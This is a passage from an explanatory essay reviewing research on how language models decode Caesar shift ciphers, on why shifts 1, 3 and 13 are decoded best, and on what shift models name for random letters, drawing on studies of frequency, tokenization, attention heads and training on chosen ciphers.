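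Musawi and Lu tested GPT-4o in December 2024 on shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12, with 25 ordinary texts and 25 made of nonsense words. When the prompt let it answer however it liked, GPT-4o listed the letters one by one before decoding. Its decoding accuracy at three of the shifts was:

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

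Musawi and Lu attribute the high score on rot-3 to its frequency on the web. The first row fits that explanation, but it would also fit if the model made more mistakes the further it had to count through the alphabet. Testing rot-13 would have distinguished between these explanations, but Musawi and Lu didn't include it.

The second row is more surprising, because rot-3 has no advantage on nonsense words, whereas o1-preview did better on the common cipher only when the text was improbable. The two results may be compatible, because even the least probable sentences given to o1-preview consisted of real words. A model that had memorized whole enciphered words, such as "gur" for "the", could use that memory on those sentences but not on nonsense words. Memorized words can't fully explain the advantage of rot-13, since GPT-4 also did better on nonsense words in rot-13 than in rot-4 when it decoded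 them letter by letter.

GPT-4o did worse when it had to give only the answer than when it could write out the letters first. With encoding and decoding averaged, its accuracy on ordinary text fell from 82% to 64% at a shift of 3, from 40% to 11% at 6, and from 34% to 4% at 9. The drop was larger at 6 and 9, where the model had less memorized material to draw on.

DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, still had difficulty with encoding. Musawi and Lu asked it five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, and it failed every time. In four of the answers, it produced the right letters but swapped two adjacent ones. These errors seem to come from putting the word together rather than from shifting its letters.

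*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on rot-13 and eight other ciphers, using 262 invented private records, such as a person's date of birth and passport number. The prompt didn't name the cipher, so the models had to work out the rule from three solved examples. DeepSeek-R1 got 73% of the rot-13 messages right, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, got 32%. DeepSeek built both from the same base model, so comparing them is close to comparing one model with reasoning on and off.

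But reasoning training wasn't necessary for a high score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, had the highest rot-13 score, 83%, while the full version of OpenAI's o1 got 60%. On the same records, o1 scored 79% on Atbash, which swaps a with z, b with y and so on. If rot-13 is more common on the web than Atbash, as seems likely, o1 did better on the rarer cipher. Li and colleagues tested no other rotation, so their results don't show whether these models are more accurate on rot-13 than on rot-12.

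The most recent and smallest trial is in Sweigart (2026), *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* In April, Sweigart sent several chatbots one rot-13 message with an instruction to call the sender Christopher if they could read it. OpenAI's Instant 5.2, DeepSeek's instant model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro all called the sender Christopher. A safety filter that reacts to cipher-like text paused the chat before Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could answer.

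Sweigart concludes that even "instant" models can read Caesar ciphers. That is probably true, but a single message in the most familiar shift is weak evidence. The trial also doesn't show what the models can do without writing out intermediate steps. DeepSeek's instant model spent 21 seconds on the message, guessed at the start that it was rot-13, and then wrote out the letters.

### Decoding in text and decoding with code

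Musawi and Lu also asked GPT-4o to write a Python function for the cipher and then state the answer, without letting it run the function. When they ran the functions themselves, every one gave the correct output. GPT-4o's stated answers were no better than with the other prompts, so it could fail to decode a message even after writing a correct function for that shift.

Models often call tools unnecessarily. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models a mixture of tasks and let them decide whether to use tools. On 750 easy tasks, which most models can solve without tools, the small Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls and Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482. To compare accuracy on different shifts fairly, researchers have to turn tools off or forbid code in the prompt, as Chen and colleagues did.

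The distinction matters less in practice, since current systems can solve ciphers far harder than any of the 25 shifts. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times from October 2026, describes dozens of new solutions to historical ciphers by people using general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

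An 1809 letter to Marshal Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, was written in a cipher with 155 different signs. Each common letter of the alphabet has several interchangeable signs, so no single shift can decode the text. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and a low-resolution scan, and had the solution six hours later. The model found a partial key on the web that nobody had linked to this letter. The key covered 33 of the signs, and the model used it to work out the rest.

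The model used web research, so this isn't a test of decoding in text alone, and it doesn't show whether rot-12 still takes more reasoning than rot-13.

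## Asking models to name the shift behind random letters

The prompts in the tests of GPT-4 and o1-preview stated the shift, so the scores don't show which shift a model would guess without evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured this in November. They gave three small chat models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters don't support one answer over another, so any preference (giving one answer more probability than another) comes from the model and its reading of the question.

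The paper is mainly about social stereotypes, and the cipher question was a controlled test of its method. The models were Google's Gemma 3 1B (about 1 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 4B (about 4 billion), and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B (about 3 billion).

### Why random letters give no clue

Cheng and colleagues told the model that the text "was encrypted using a Caesar cipher", gave it the string, and asked for the shift as a single integer from 0 (no change) to 25. They used 200 strings of varying length, with every letter equally likely at each position.

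The Bayesian account of decoding errors also applies to guessing the shift. For a string x and a shift k, P(k | x) is proportional to P(x | k) × P(k). If the original text was random too, P(x | k) is the same for all 26 shifts, so they differ only in P(k), the model's preference before it sees any text.

A model might instead assume that the original text was English. A single random string could then contain a clue by accident. It might contain "gur", which is "the" shifted by 13, but it is just as likely to contain "aol", which is "the" shifted by 7. Averaged over many strings, these accidental clues favor no particular shift.

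### From probabilities to preferences

For each string, the researchers computed the log probability that the model gave to each of the 26 answers. They then took one answer as a reference and compared the other 25 with it:

y(i, k) = log [P(k | string i) / P(reference | string i)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a probability of 30% to a shift of 3, 6% to a shift of 13 and 1% to the reference. The log-ratios are then log 30, or 3.4, for the shift of 3 and log 6, or 1.8, for the shift of 13. Log-ratios are convenient because they can take any value, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

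The method assumes that the 25 log-ratios for each string are a shared vector of preferences, u, plus random noise:

y(i, k) = u(k) + noise

For text that does contain clues, there is a third term for the evidence in the prompt. With random letters this term is constant.

The best-fitting u has to be close to all 200 sets of log-ratios, but the method also includes a mild assumption that preferences are not extreme. If the noise is Gaussian and has the same standard deviation, σ, for every answer, the solution is

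u(k) = (average of y(i, k) over the strings) × 200 / (200 + σ²)

With σ = 1, the last factor is 0.995, so the result is almost the average of the log-ratios. Converting u back into probabilities gives the model's preference for each of the 26 shifts.

Cheng and colleagues also calculated 95% credible intervals, treating the uncertainty around the best fit as a bell curve. With σ = 1 again, the interval for the ratio of an answer's probability to the reference's would extend about 15% either way. Narrow intervals mean that 200 strings were enough to estimate the average precisely. All 200 prompts used the same wording, so the intervals don't show whether another wording would give the same preferences.

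The researchers first tested the method on artificial data. They made up a distribution over the shifts with several peaks, added evidence that favored shifts of 12 or 18, and added noise. The method recovered the true distribution very closely, and the true values lay inside the 95% intervals. A plain average of the outputs was less accurate because the added evidence distorted it.

This confirms that the calculation works when the data have the assumed form. But the method can't yet estimate the evidence in a prompt, which Cheng and colleagues suggest as future work, so they presumably supplied it in the check. Random letters contain no such evidence to remove, and most of the advantage over simple averaging disappears.

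### Low shifts in Gemma, higher ones in Llama

All three models clearly preferred some shifts over others, with fairly narrow intervals. Both Gemma models concentrated on a few shifts, mostly low ones. Gemma 3 4B had a single dominant shift, which the researchers tentatively link to the traditional Caesar shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to higher shifts than the Gemma models did.

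Cheng and colleagues chart the probabilities but don't give the figure for 13 in any of the three models or describe 13 as the most probable answer for any of them. If the models' probabilities followed the counts in C4, 13 would be the most probable answer in all three. It isn't in Gemma 3 4B, at least, so how often the web mentions a shift can't be the only thing that determines how likely a model is to name it.

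That result is much weaker than it might seem, because a model might give an answer other than 13 for several ordinary reasons, even if frequency explains how well it decodes.

### Favorite numbers

Chat models have favorite numbers even when the question has nothing to do with ciphers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models for a random integer in a given range and computed the exact probability of each answer. The models included the three from the cipher experiment:

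| Model | Shifts named for random letters | Favorite from 1 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | A few, mostly low | 15, with over 99% |
| Gemma 3 4B | One dominant low shift | 17, with over 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Spread out, with more weight on higher shifts | 14, with a further 20% on 17 |

Gemma 3 4B favored a low number on the cipher question even though 17 was an allowed answer, so a general bias toward 17 can't explain its choice. Something in the question must have changed its answer, but not necessarily through knowledge of ciphers. When the range was only 1 to 5, 3 was the most common answer in 30 of Ansari's 33 tests of tuned models. A model that tended to give small numbers for shifts might therefore answer 3 without having learned anything about the Caesar cipher.

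Llama's result looks more like a tendency to pick certain numbers. On the range from 1 to 30, its answers were also far less concentrated than the Gemma models' answers, and it put a good deal of weight on numbers in the teens. The same tendency may explain its spread toward higher shifts.

Web text may also have little to do with these favorites. Before instruction tuning, Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 3.1%, slightly below the 3.3% of an even spread over 30 numbers. After tuning, it gave 17 more than 99.9%. Cheng and colleagues tested only tuned models, so tuning could have replaced any preference among shifts that the models had learned from the web. The untuned versions of all three models are public, and running the same 200 strings through them would better test the frequency explanation.

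The models' favorite numbers also change easily with the setup. Asked for a number from 1 to 30, Qwen3-1.7B gave 12 a probability of 81% when it could begin its reply freely. When Ansari began the reply with "Answer:", it gave 15 a probability of 99%. The larger Qwen3-8B gave 17 at least 95% in both setups, but in *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026), it gave 53% to 15 and 47% to 17. Huang and Liu worded their prompts differently and kept the model's own text before the number.

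Huang and Liu could change a model's favorite number by switching off one neuron. When they asked Qwen3-4B for numbers from 1 to 40, this raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%. They consider it an open question how such preferences arise in training. The cipher experiment used a single wording for all 200 strings, so it can't distinguish a stable belief about shifts from a habit that another phrasing would change.

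### The words "Caesar cipher"

Even a model whose answers closely matched frequencies on the web might not answer 13, because the question was about a Caesar cipher and people who write about a shift of 13 usually call it ROT13. The relevant frequency is how often each shift appears in text about the Caesar cipher, where 3 is probably the most common. McCoy and colleagues counted all the names together, so their totals don't give this frequency.

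Musawi and Lu asked six models, "Do you know the Caesar cipher?" All six defined it correctly and gave an example. The first example used a shift of 3 in three of the answers, including GPT-4o's, and a shift of 1 in the other three. None of the printed answers uses 13. The models were illustrating a cipher rather than guessing a shift, but the examples associated with a cipher's name are likely to influence a guess too.

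A peak at 3 could therefore reflect a different frequency from the one the C4 count measured. Asking about a "shift cipher" would be more neutral, while "ROT cipher" would probably favor 13.

### Scoring two-digit answers

Part of the difference between Gemma and Llama could come from how their tokenizers handle numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists the number 10 as two tokens in Gemma but one in Llama 3. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama versions have a separate token for every number of up to three digits.

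For Gemma, then, the answers "1" and "13" start with the same token. Ansari therefore multiplies the probability of each number by the probability that the model stops right after it. Without that factor, the probability of 1 would include every answer from 10 to 19, and the probability of 2 would include every answer from 20 to 25. For example, when Gemma 3 4B picks a random number from 1 to 30, it almost always writes "1" and then "7". The model almost never answers 1, but without the stop factor 1 would look as likely as 17.

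Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they scored two-digit answers. If they left out the stop factor, the scores would lean toward low shifts in both Gemma models but not in Llama, which is roughly the difference they found. But this mistake wouldn't create a peak at 3, because none of the allowed two-digit answers begins with 3. It would therefore explain extra weight on 1 and 2 better than it would explain the dominant shift in Gemma 3 4B, if that shift is Caesar's shift of 3.

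### A preferred shift and a well-decoded one

A model's preferred shift is the one it names when the text gives no clue. A shift is well decoded if the model can recover the message after being told the shift. The frequency explanation is about which shifts a model decodes well, and these may not include its preferred shift.

In Musawi and Lu's test, Llama 3.1 8B chose a shift of 3 to illustrate the Caesar cipher and correctly turned a into d and b into e. But it decoded none of the test's messages correctly at shifts of 3, 6, 9 or 12, and neither did the 70-billion-parameter version. A model can name 3 just by recalling a fact about the cipher, but to decode a message it has to get many letters right in a row.

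GPT-4o also often failed to apply a cipher that it had written out correctly in full. Musawi and Lu told it to write out a table of letter pairs before giving the encoded or decoded text. Nearly all of its tables were in a valid format, and every one of those was correct. But with ordinary text, it got only 10% of the messages right at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9.

GPT-4 decodes shifts of 1, 3 and 13 best, and Chen and colleagues describe the same pattern in Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody seems to have asked either model to name the shift behind random letters. The three models that were asked are so small that they probably can't decode most shifts, so there is no accuracy curve to compare with their preferences.

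The closest available comparison is the steering experiment by Gross and colleagues, in which the same Llama 3.2 3B defaulted to rot-13. If GPT-4o labeled those outputs correctly, a model may have one default when it writes enciphered text and another when it names a shift.

A model's preference for certain shifts can affect how it decodes a short message when the prompt doesn't give the shift. For example, "phorq" decodes to "melon" under rot-3 and "cubed" under rot-13. Both are ordinary words, so the model's answer should depend mostly on which shift it prefers. A whole sentence almost always has only one sensible reading, which a competent decoder would find regardless of its preference.

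## What else sets shifts 1, 3 and 13 apart

Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web, but they differ from the other 22 in other ways too. A shift of 1 is the smallest, while a shift of 13 is its own inverse and appears in different kinds of text from shifts of 1 and 3. Any of these differences might make a shift easier for a model, even if that shift weren't especially common in its training data.

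### Reading rot-3 but not rot-23

To decode rot-3, a model moves each letter back three places, so k becomes h. Decoding rot-23 is the same as encoding rot-3, because each letter moves forward three places and h becomes k. Any page that turns HELLO into KHOOR illustrates this forward shift. Yet in the tests by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 decoded 76% of the rot-3 messages and under 3% of the rot-23 messages. It also did much better at a shift of 1 than at a shift of 25.

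Anyone with a written table of letter pairs for rot-3 can read the table backwards to apply rot-23. GPT-4 either had no such table or couldn't use it that way.

The model may have learned the pairs in one direction only. Models learn to predict later text from earlier text, so a page that gives the scrambled sentence before the plain one provides practice in decoding. If the plain sentence comes first, the page provides practice in encoding, and a model might not be able to reverse the mapping.

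The other possibility is that GPT-4 could move letters forward three places but didn't connect this with an instruction to move them back 23. Musawi and Lu found that a later model, GPT-4o, could make the forward shift, encoding 64% of ordinary texts correctly with a shift of 3 without writing out the letters first. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4's encoding on rot-13 and a rare cipher, but not on rot-3. Giving GPT-4 the rot-23 messages with an instruction to move each letter forward three places would distinguish the two possibilities.

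In both cases, the frequency explanation works only if we count how often a model has seen the task in the direction, and perhaps under the name, that the test uses. If we counted both directions, rot-23 would be exactly as common as rot-3, because every worked example of one contains the letter pairs of the other.

Rot-13 is the exception because it is its own inverse, so the same letter replacements encode and decode. A page that shows only "the" becoming "gur" therefore gives a model practice with replacements it needs for decoding, while a page that shows only "the" becoming "wkh" does not. There is also less to memorize with Rot-13, since its 26 replacements are 13 two-letter swaps.

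This could be a large advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten worked examples of every cipher put the plain text first. Then only a tenth of the rot-3 examples would give practice in decoding, but all the rot-13 examples would. A model that saw equal numbers of each would get ten times as much practice decoding rot-13 as rot-3.

However, this advantage applies only to single letters. For a model that memorizes whole words, learning that "the" becomes "gur" doesn't help it turn "gur" into "the". An advantage for rot-13 fits GPT-3.5, which could decode no other shift, but makes it harder to explain why GPT-4 scored lower on rot-13 than on rot-1 and rot-3.

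### The same mapping, with different results

GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences from rot-13 much better than it encoded them. Both tasks use the same letter mapping, so a model that applied it one letter at a time would do equally well at both, and the mapping's frequency can't explain the difference.

The probability of the output can, because knowledge of English helps a model fix small mistakes only when the correct answer is in English.

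One of McCoy and colleagues' examples shows the kind of mistake that goes unfixed. GPT-4 had to encode "In a word, governance has been frustrating daily." Its answer decodes to "govance" for "governance", "frustring" for "frustrating" and "dayly" for "daily". Nearly every letter it wrote was a correct rot-13 replacement for a letter in the original word, but it left some letters out. If it had been decoding, it would probably have written "governance" instead of "govance".

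If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when English gives less help. McCoy and colleagues tested both directions on the ordinary news sentences and on the shuffled sentences with unlikely words:

| Sentences | GPT-4 decoding rot-13 | GPT-4 encoding rot-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 21% |
| Unlikely words, shuffled | 13% | 11% |

The gap fell from 30 percentage points to 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 sentences. Encoding also got worse on the shuffled sentences, though by less. McCoy and colleagues had predicted a weaker effect of this kind, because a model has probably seen the enciphered forms of common words like "time" more often than those of rare words like "emit".

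Decoding may be more common than encoding in training data if scrambled text usually comes before its translation, which could support the frequency explanation. Nobody has counted how often this happens, and tutorials often put the plain text first. The order of the text also wouldn't explain why the gap nearly disappears on shuffled sentences.

A model's tendency to produce fluent English can also make decoding worse. Musawi and Lu had GPT-4o encode and decode ordinary texts at shifts of 6, 9 and 12, giving only the answer. It did badly at these shifts. It got the third letter right 74% of the time when encoding but only 48% when decoding. Its character error rate, which measures how far an answer is from the correct text, was 30% for encoding and 55% for decoding. When GPT-4o is bad at a cipher, it seems to decode the text into fluent English that departs from the message.

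Another possible reason for that result is that encoding at these shifts moves letters forward and decoding moves them back, and moving forward may be easier for a model. This can't explain the rot-13 results, because shifting 13 places in either direction gives the same letter.

### The next letter of the alphabet

Rot-1 is the simplest shift, since encoding just means replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. A model can learn alphabetical order without seeing a cipher, because much ordinary text has items labeled A, B and C.

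An attention head is a part of a model that takes information from one token and passes a transformed version of it to another position in the text. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next item, such as Monday into Tuesday or A into B. They tested heads on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and the letters A to Z. A head qualified if it favored the correct next item over every other item in the sequence for more than half of the test tokens. They found such heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

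In random passages of web text and other writing, one of these heads helped a model predict the B after "boxazomycin A and". Models may therefore get better at rot-1 from text that a count of cipher names would not include.

But successor heads don't explain GPT-4's score on rot-1 well, because they move in the wrong direction. Decoding rot-1 requires the previous letter, and Gould and colleagues found that the heads were biased against items earlier in a sequence. They would be most useful for decoding rot-25, which GPT-4 could hardly do. They also don't treat the alphabet as a circle the way a cipher does. Gould and colleagues counted Monday as the successor of Sunday, but not A as the successor of Z.

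GPT-4 might have other components that step backward, or might use its forward steps only when a prompt mentions the next letter. Researchers outside OpenAI can't check. Even models of similar size and ability can differ in how their components work. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models that continued sequences of days, months and numbers with 76% to 81% accuracy. The leading candidates for successor heads attended mainly to the current item in OLMo 1B and OLMoE, but the one in Pythia 1B put 91% of its attention on the previous token.

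Models may use some of the same components for larger steps as for steps of 1. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports that important attention heads behaved similarly whether a number sequence went up by 1 or by 2 or more at a time.

The most direct study of letter shifts is by Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. They asked Google's Gemma 2 9B to continue a pattern from 16 examples of single letters and their replacements, such as c becoming e. They tried every shift from −12 to 13, where a negative number means moving backward. The model did notably well only at −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13.

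Simplicity explains most of this list. Five of the six shifts are short steps, and shifts of 2, −1 and −2 (the last two are rot-25 and rot-24) are not among the three most common on the web. But simplicity can't explain why 13 is on the list, because 13 is as far as a letter can move. It could be there because it is common, or because shifting forward or backward by 13 gives the same letter.

The model's success at 3 but not −3 has two plausible explanations. Rot-3 is the Caesar cipher, so the model has probably seen it more often. Or stepping forward, as successor heads do, may be easier for the model than stepping back.

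Ye and colleagues also looked for the components responsible, starting with a different task in which every sum in the prompt was one too high (1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5). They found six attention heads that carried the extra "+1" from the examples to the new sum. With those heads intact, Gemma got 86% of the altered sums right. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from ordinary addition, Gemma added normally and got none right.

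The same replacement lowered Gemma's accuracy on letter shifts substantially, though not to zero. Switching off three more heads had a clearer effect. Some of the components that shift letters are therefore also used for arithmetic, so a model could improve at a rare cipher by practicing a different task. Ye and colleagues found that the model used these heads wherever it did reasonably well, but that doesn't mean it counted 13 places for rot-13, because the heads carry a rule from the examples to the new case, and the rule might be a memorized table.

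A single letter is also much easier than a message. Gemma did too badly on strings of several letters for Ye and colleagues to study how it did the task. GPT-4 may therefore be able to shift one letter by two places even though it fails on rot-2 sentences.

### How the scrambled text splits into tokens

Some ciphers might be easier because their scrambled text breaks into more convenient tokens. Text that looks more like English tends to split into fewer tokens, and some shifts produce more word-like strings than others. A shift of 19 turns "the" into "max", an English word, while a shift of 3 turns it into "wkh", which has no vowel.

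Standard English letter frequencies allow a rough comparison. In ordinary text about 38% of letters are vowels, but in scrambled text the share depends on which letters the cipher turns into a, e, i, o and u:

| Shift | Vowels in the scrambled text | GPT-4's decoding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 82% |
| 2 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 14% | 76% |
| 12 | 26% | under 3% |
| 13 | 21% | 51% |

GPT-4 did well on rot-3 and badly on rot-12, the opposite of what we would expect if word-like text were easier to decode. Vowels are only a crude guide to the number of tokens, but McCoy and colleagues controlled for the actual number when they compared rot-13 with rot-2, and rot-13 was still easier.

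Ye and colleagues ran a cleaner test. Every example was a single letter with a space before it, so each letter was one token at every shift. Gemma still did well at 13 and badly at 12, and differences in how the messages split into tokens can't have caused that gap. For strings of several letters, they put a space before each letter to stop the tokenizer from joining them. Gemma still failed, so splitting a message into letters isn't enough to make the task easy.

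Tokens may matter a great deal outside the ordinary alphabet. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* describes a test of a similar cipher, which adds a fixed number to each character's code in Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of most writing systems. Models had to decode six messages at each offset without being told the offset or writing any working. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse as the offset moved away from zero, except that it was almost perfectly accurate at an offset of 118,784, which turns letters into symbols for Byzantine musical notation.

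Hardly anyone writes English in Byzantine musical symbols, so widespread use as a cipher can't explain the model's accuracy at this offset. A possible reason is that one of OpenAI's public tokenizers splits nearly all of these symbols into three tokens. The first two never change, and the third token's number goes up by one with each letter. A model could ignore the first two tokens and treat the third as the letter. As the essay points out, the model never uses the token numbers themselves, so their order is only a hint. The model might also have learned the mapping from another task that involves the raw bytes behind these characters.

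There is little evidence that tokens produce the peaks among the 25 ordinary shifts. But the Byzantine case shows that a rare shift can be easy if the text reaches the model in a convenient form.

### Forum posts, tutorials and program code

A model may learn much more from a thousand pages about one cipher than from a thousand pages about another. Rot-1 and rot-3 appear mostly in tutorials, which often include the translations that rot-13 forum posts leave out. A model can still learn from those forum posts which scrambled words are common and which tend to follow each other. The surrounding English may also give some idea of what the hidden text is about, which would reward a model for decoding part of it.

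Worked pairs seem to matter less when they are in the prompt. Musawi and Lu gave GPT-4o a prompt with 50 solved examples that together covered every letter of the alphabet, but its accuracy at shifts of 6, 9 and 12 hardly improved.

Program code is a third source. Some code works for every shift, like the program that Spafford reposted. Other code is specific to rot-13, such as a function with a fixed table that matches A to Z with N to Z followed by A to M. That table contains every rot-13 letter pair, but a search for enciphered words would miss it.

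Code might therefore teach a model either the general rule or just one cipher. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can learn to carry out a procedure from its code alone. They invented three ciphers, based on the Caesar cipher and two others, so that the models wouldn't have seen them before. In one version of the training, they first trained a model on 500 programming problems, with both the code and worked examples of what the code does, and then on the code for the new ciphers, without examples.

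This kind of training worked, though less reliably than putting the code in the prompt. For Python programs in general, one piece of code could be worth up to 100 worked examples. Models also learned procedures better from code than from descriptions in ordinary language. But besides learning to predict the text of a program, they needed practice connecting other programs with their results.

That may be why code on the web didn't give GPT-4 a general method. It had surely seen programs that work for any shift, but web pages often show a program with few of its outputs. A model trained on more programs together with their outputs might do better on rare shifts, even with the same number of cipher examples.

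Later training could also narrow the gap between shifts. Companies increasingly train models on puzzles that a program can generate and check, and shift ciphers are easy to generate. If the program picks shifts at random, rot-12 will come up about as often as rot-13. Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had special training on decoding, because it wrote out the letter pairs when asked to decode but never when asked to encode. Frequency would still matter for a model trained on such puzzles, but the relevant frequencies would include those in the puzzles, which a web search can't measure.

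### Training models on chosen ciphers

Researchers can avoid guessing about training data by choosing it themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on short strings of letters. The strings were changed by two operations, rot-13, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and moving the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem combined two operations, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

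The models solved every problem that used a combination of operations from their training, but almost none that used a new combination of the same two operations. In one test, the models trained on every combination except rot-13 applied twice. This should have been easy, since the answer is the original string. They got the intermediate string right every time but the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models followed the most similar combination they had learned, in which the second operation moves the letters around.

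Models trained only on rot-13 followed by the move got every final answer right when asked for the two operations in reverse order, but their intermediate strings were always wrong. They were still applying the operations in the order they were trained on, which gives the same final answer.

After training on four-letter strings, the models got no three-letter or five-letter strings right. They also failed on new arrangements of familiar letters, so they hadn't learned rot-13 as a rule that applies to any letter in any position. Models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters showed similar patterns, as did Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after additional training on these problems.

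These results make it more believable that GPT-4 could learn rot-13 without learning rot-12, but they don't test that directly, because 13 was the only letter shift in the main experiments. The training data was also far less varied than the web. The models quickly learned a previously unseen combination when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. If ordinary models are similar, even a few generated puzzles might be enough to make them as accurate on a rare shift as on a common one.

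More varied training can produce a general method. *ALICE* (2025) describes training a model with 85 million parameters to solve substitution ciphers, which replace each letter with another according to an arbitrary table. The model wasn't given the table. The researchers kept the number of training examples fixed and changed only the number of different ciphers. The model didn't learn to solve new ciphers reliably when trained on 1,000, but it solved them almost perfectly when trained on 1,500.

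There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible substitution ciphers, so memorizing 1,500 of them wouldn't help a model with new ones. But there are only 25 shift ciphers, so a model can do well by learning each one separately. Frequent examples of three of them therefore do little to make it learn the general rule. It might have to learn that rule from other tasks, such as arithmetic, code or other ciphers.

Training on varied shifts doesn't guarantee that a model can handle a change in how often they repeat. A Vigenère cipher uses a repeating series of shifts, so the first letter might move 4 places, the second 19, and so on until the series starts again. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports on a model trained only on series of 32 shifts. It could also handle series of 16, but only with 32 examples, twice as many as necessary. With series of 20, it did little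 better than chance. A series of 16 repeated twice is also a series of 32, so the model could treat it as a familiar case, which it couldn't do with a series of 20.

Only Cook and colleagues seem to have trained models on shift examples with deliberately uneven frequencies. For comparison with learning from code, they generated worked examples of their invented ciphers and made some shifts much more common than others, to imitate rot-13's prominence on the web. They report that learning from code can reduce the biases that come from such uneven examples. This supports the idea that uneven training examples cause uneven accuracy. But their models had already had ordinary pretraining, and they compared code with examples, not different sets of frequencies with each other.

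No published study seems to have trained otherwise identical models while changing only how often each shift appears. The experiment wouldn't need large models. Researchers could train one model on text where rot-7 is the most common shift, another where rot-12 is, and a third where all 25 are equally common. If accuracy peaked at whichever shift was most common, frequency would be enough to cause the peak. If the third model still did better on rot-13 than on rot-12, some other property of 13 would have to be responsible, most likely that it is its own inverse.
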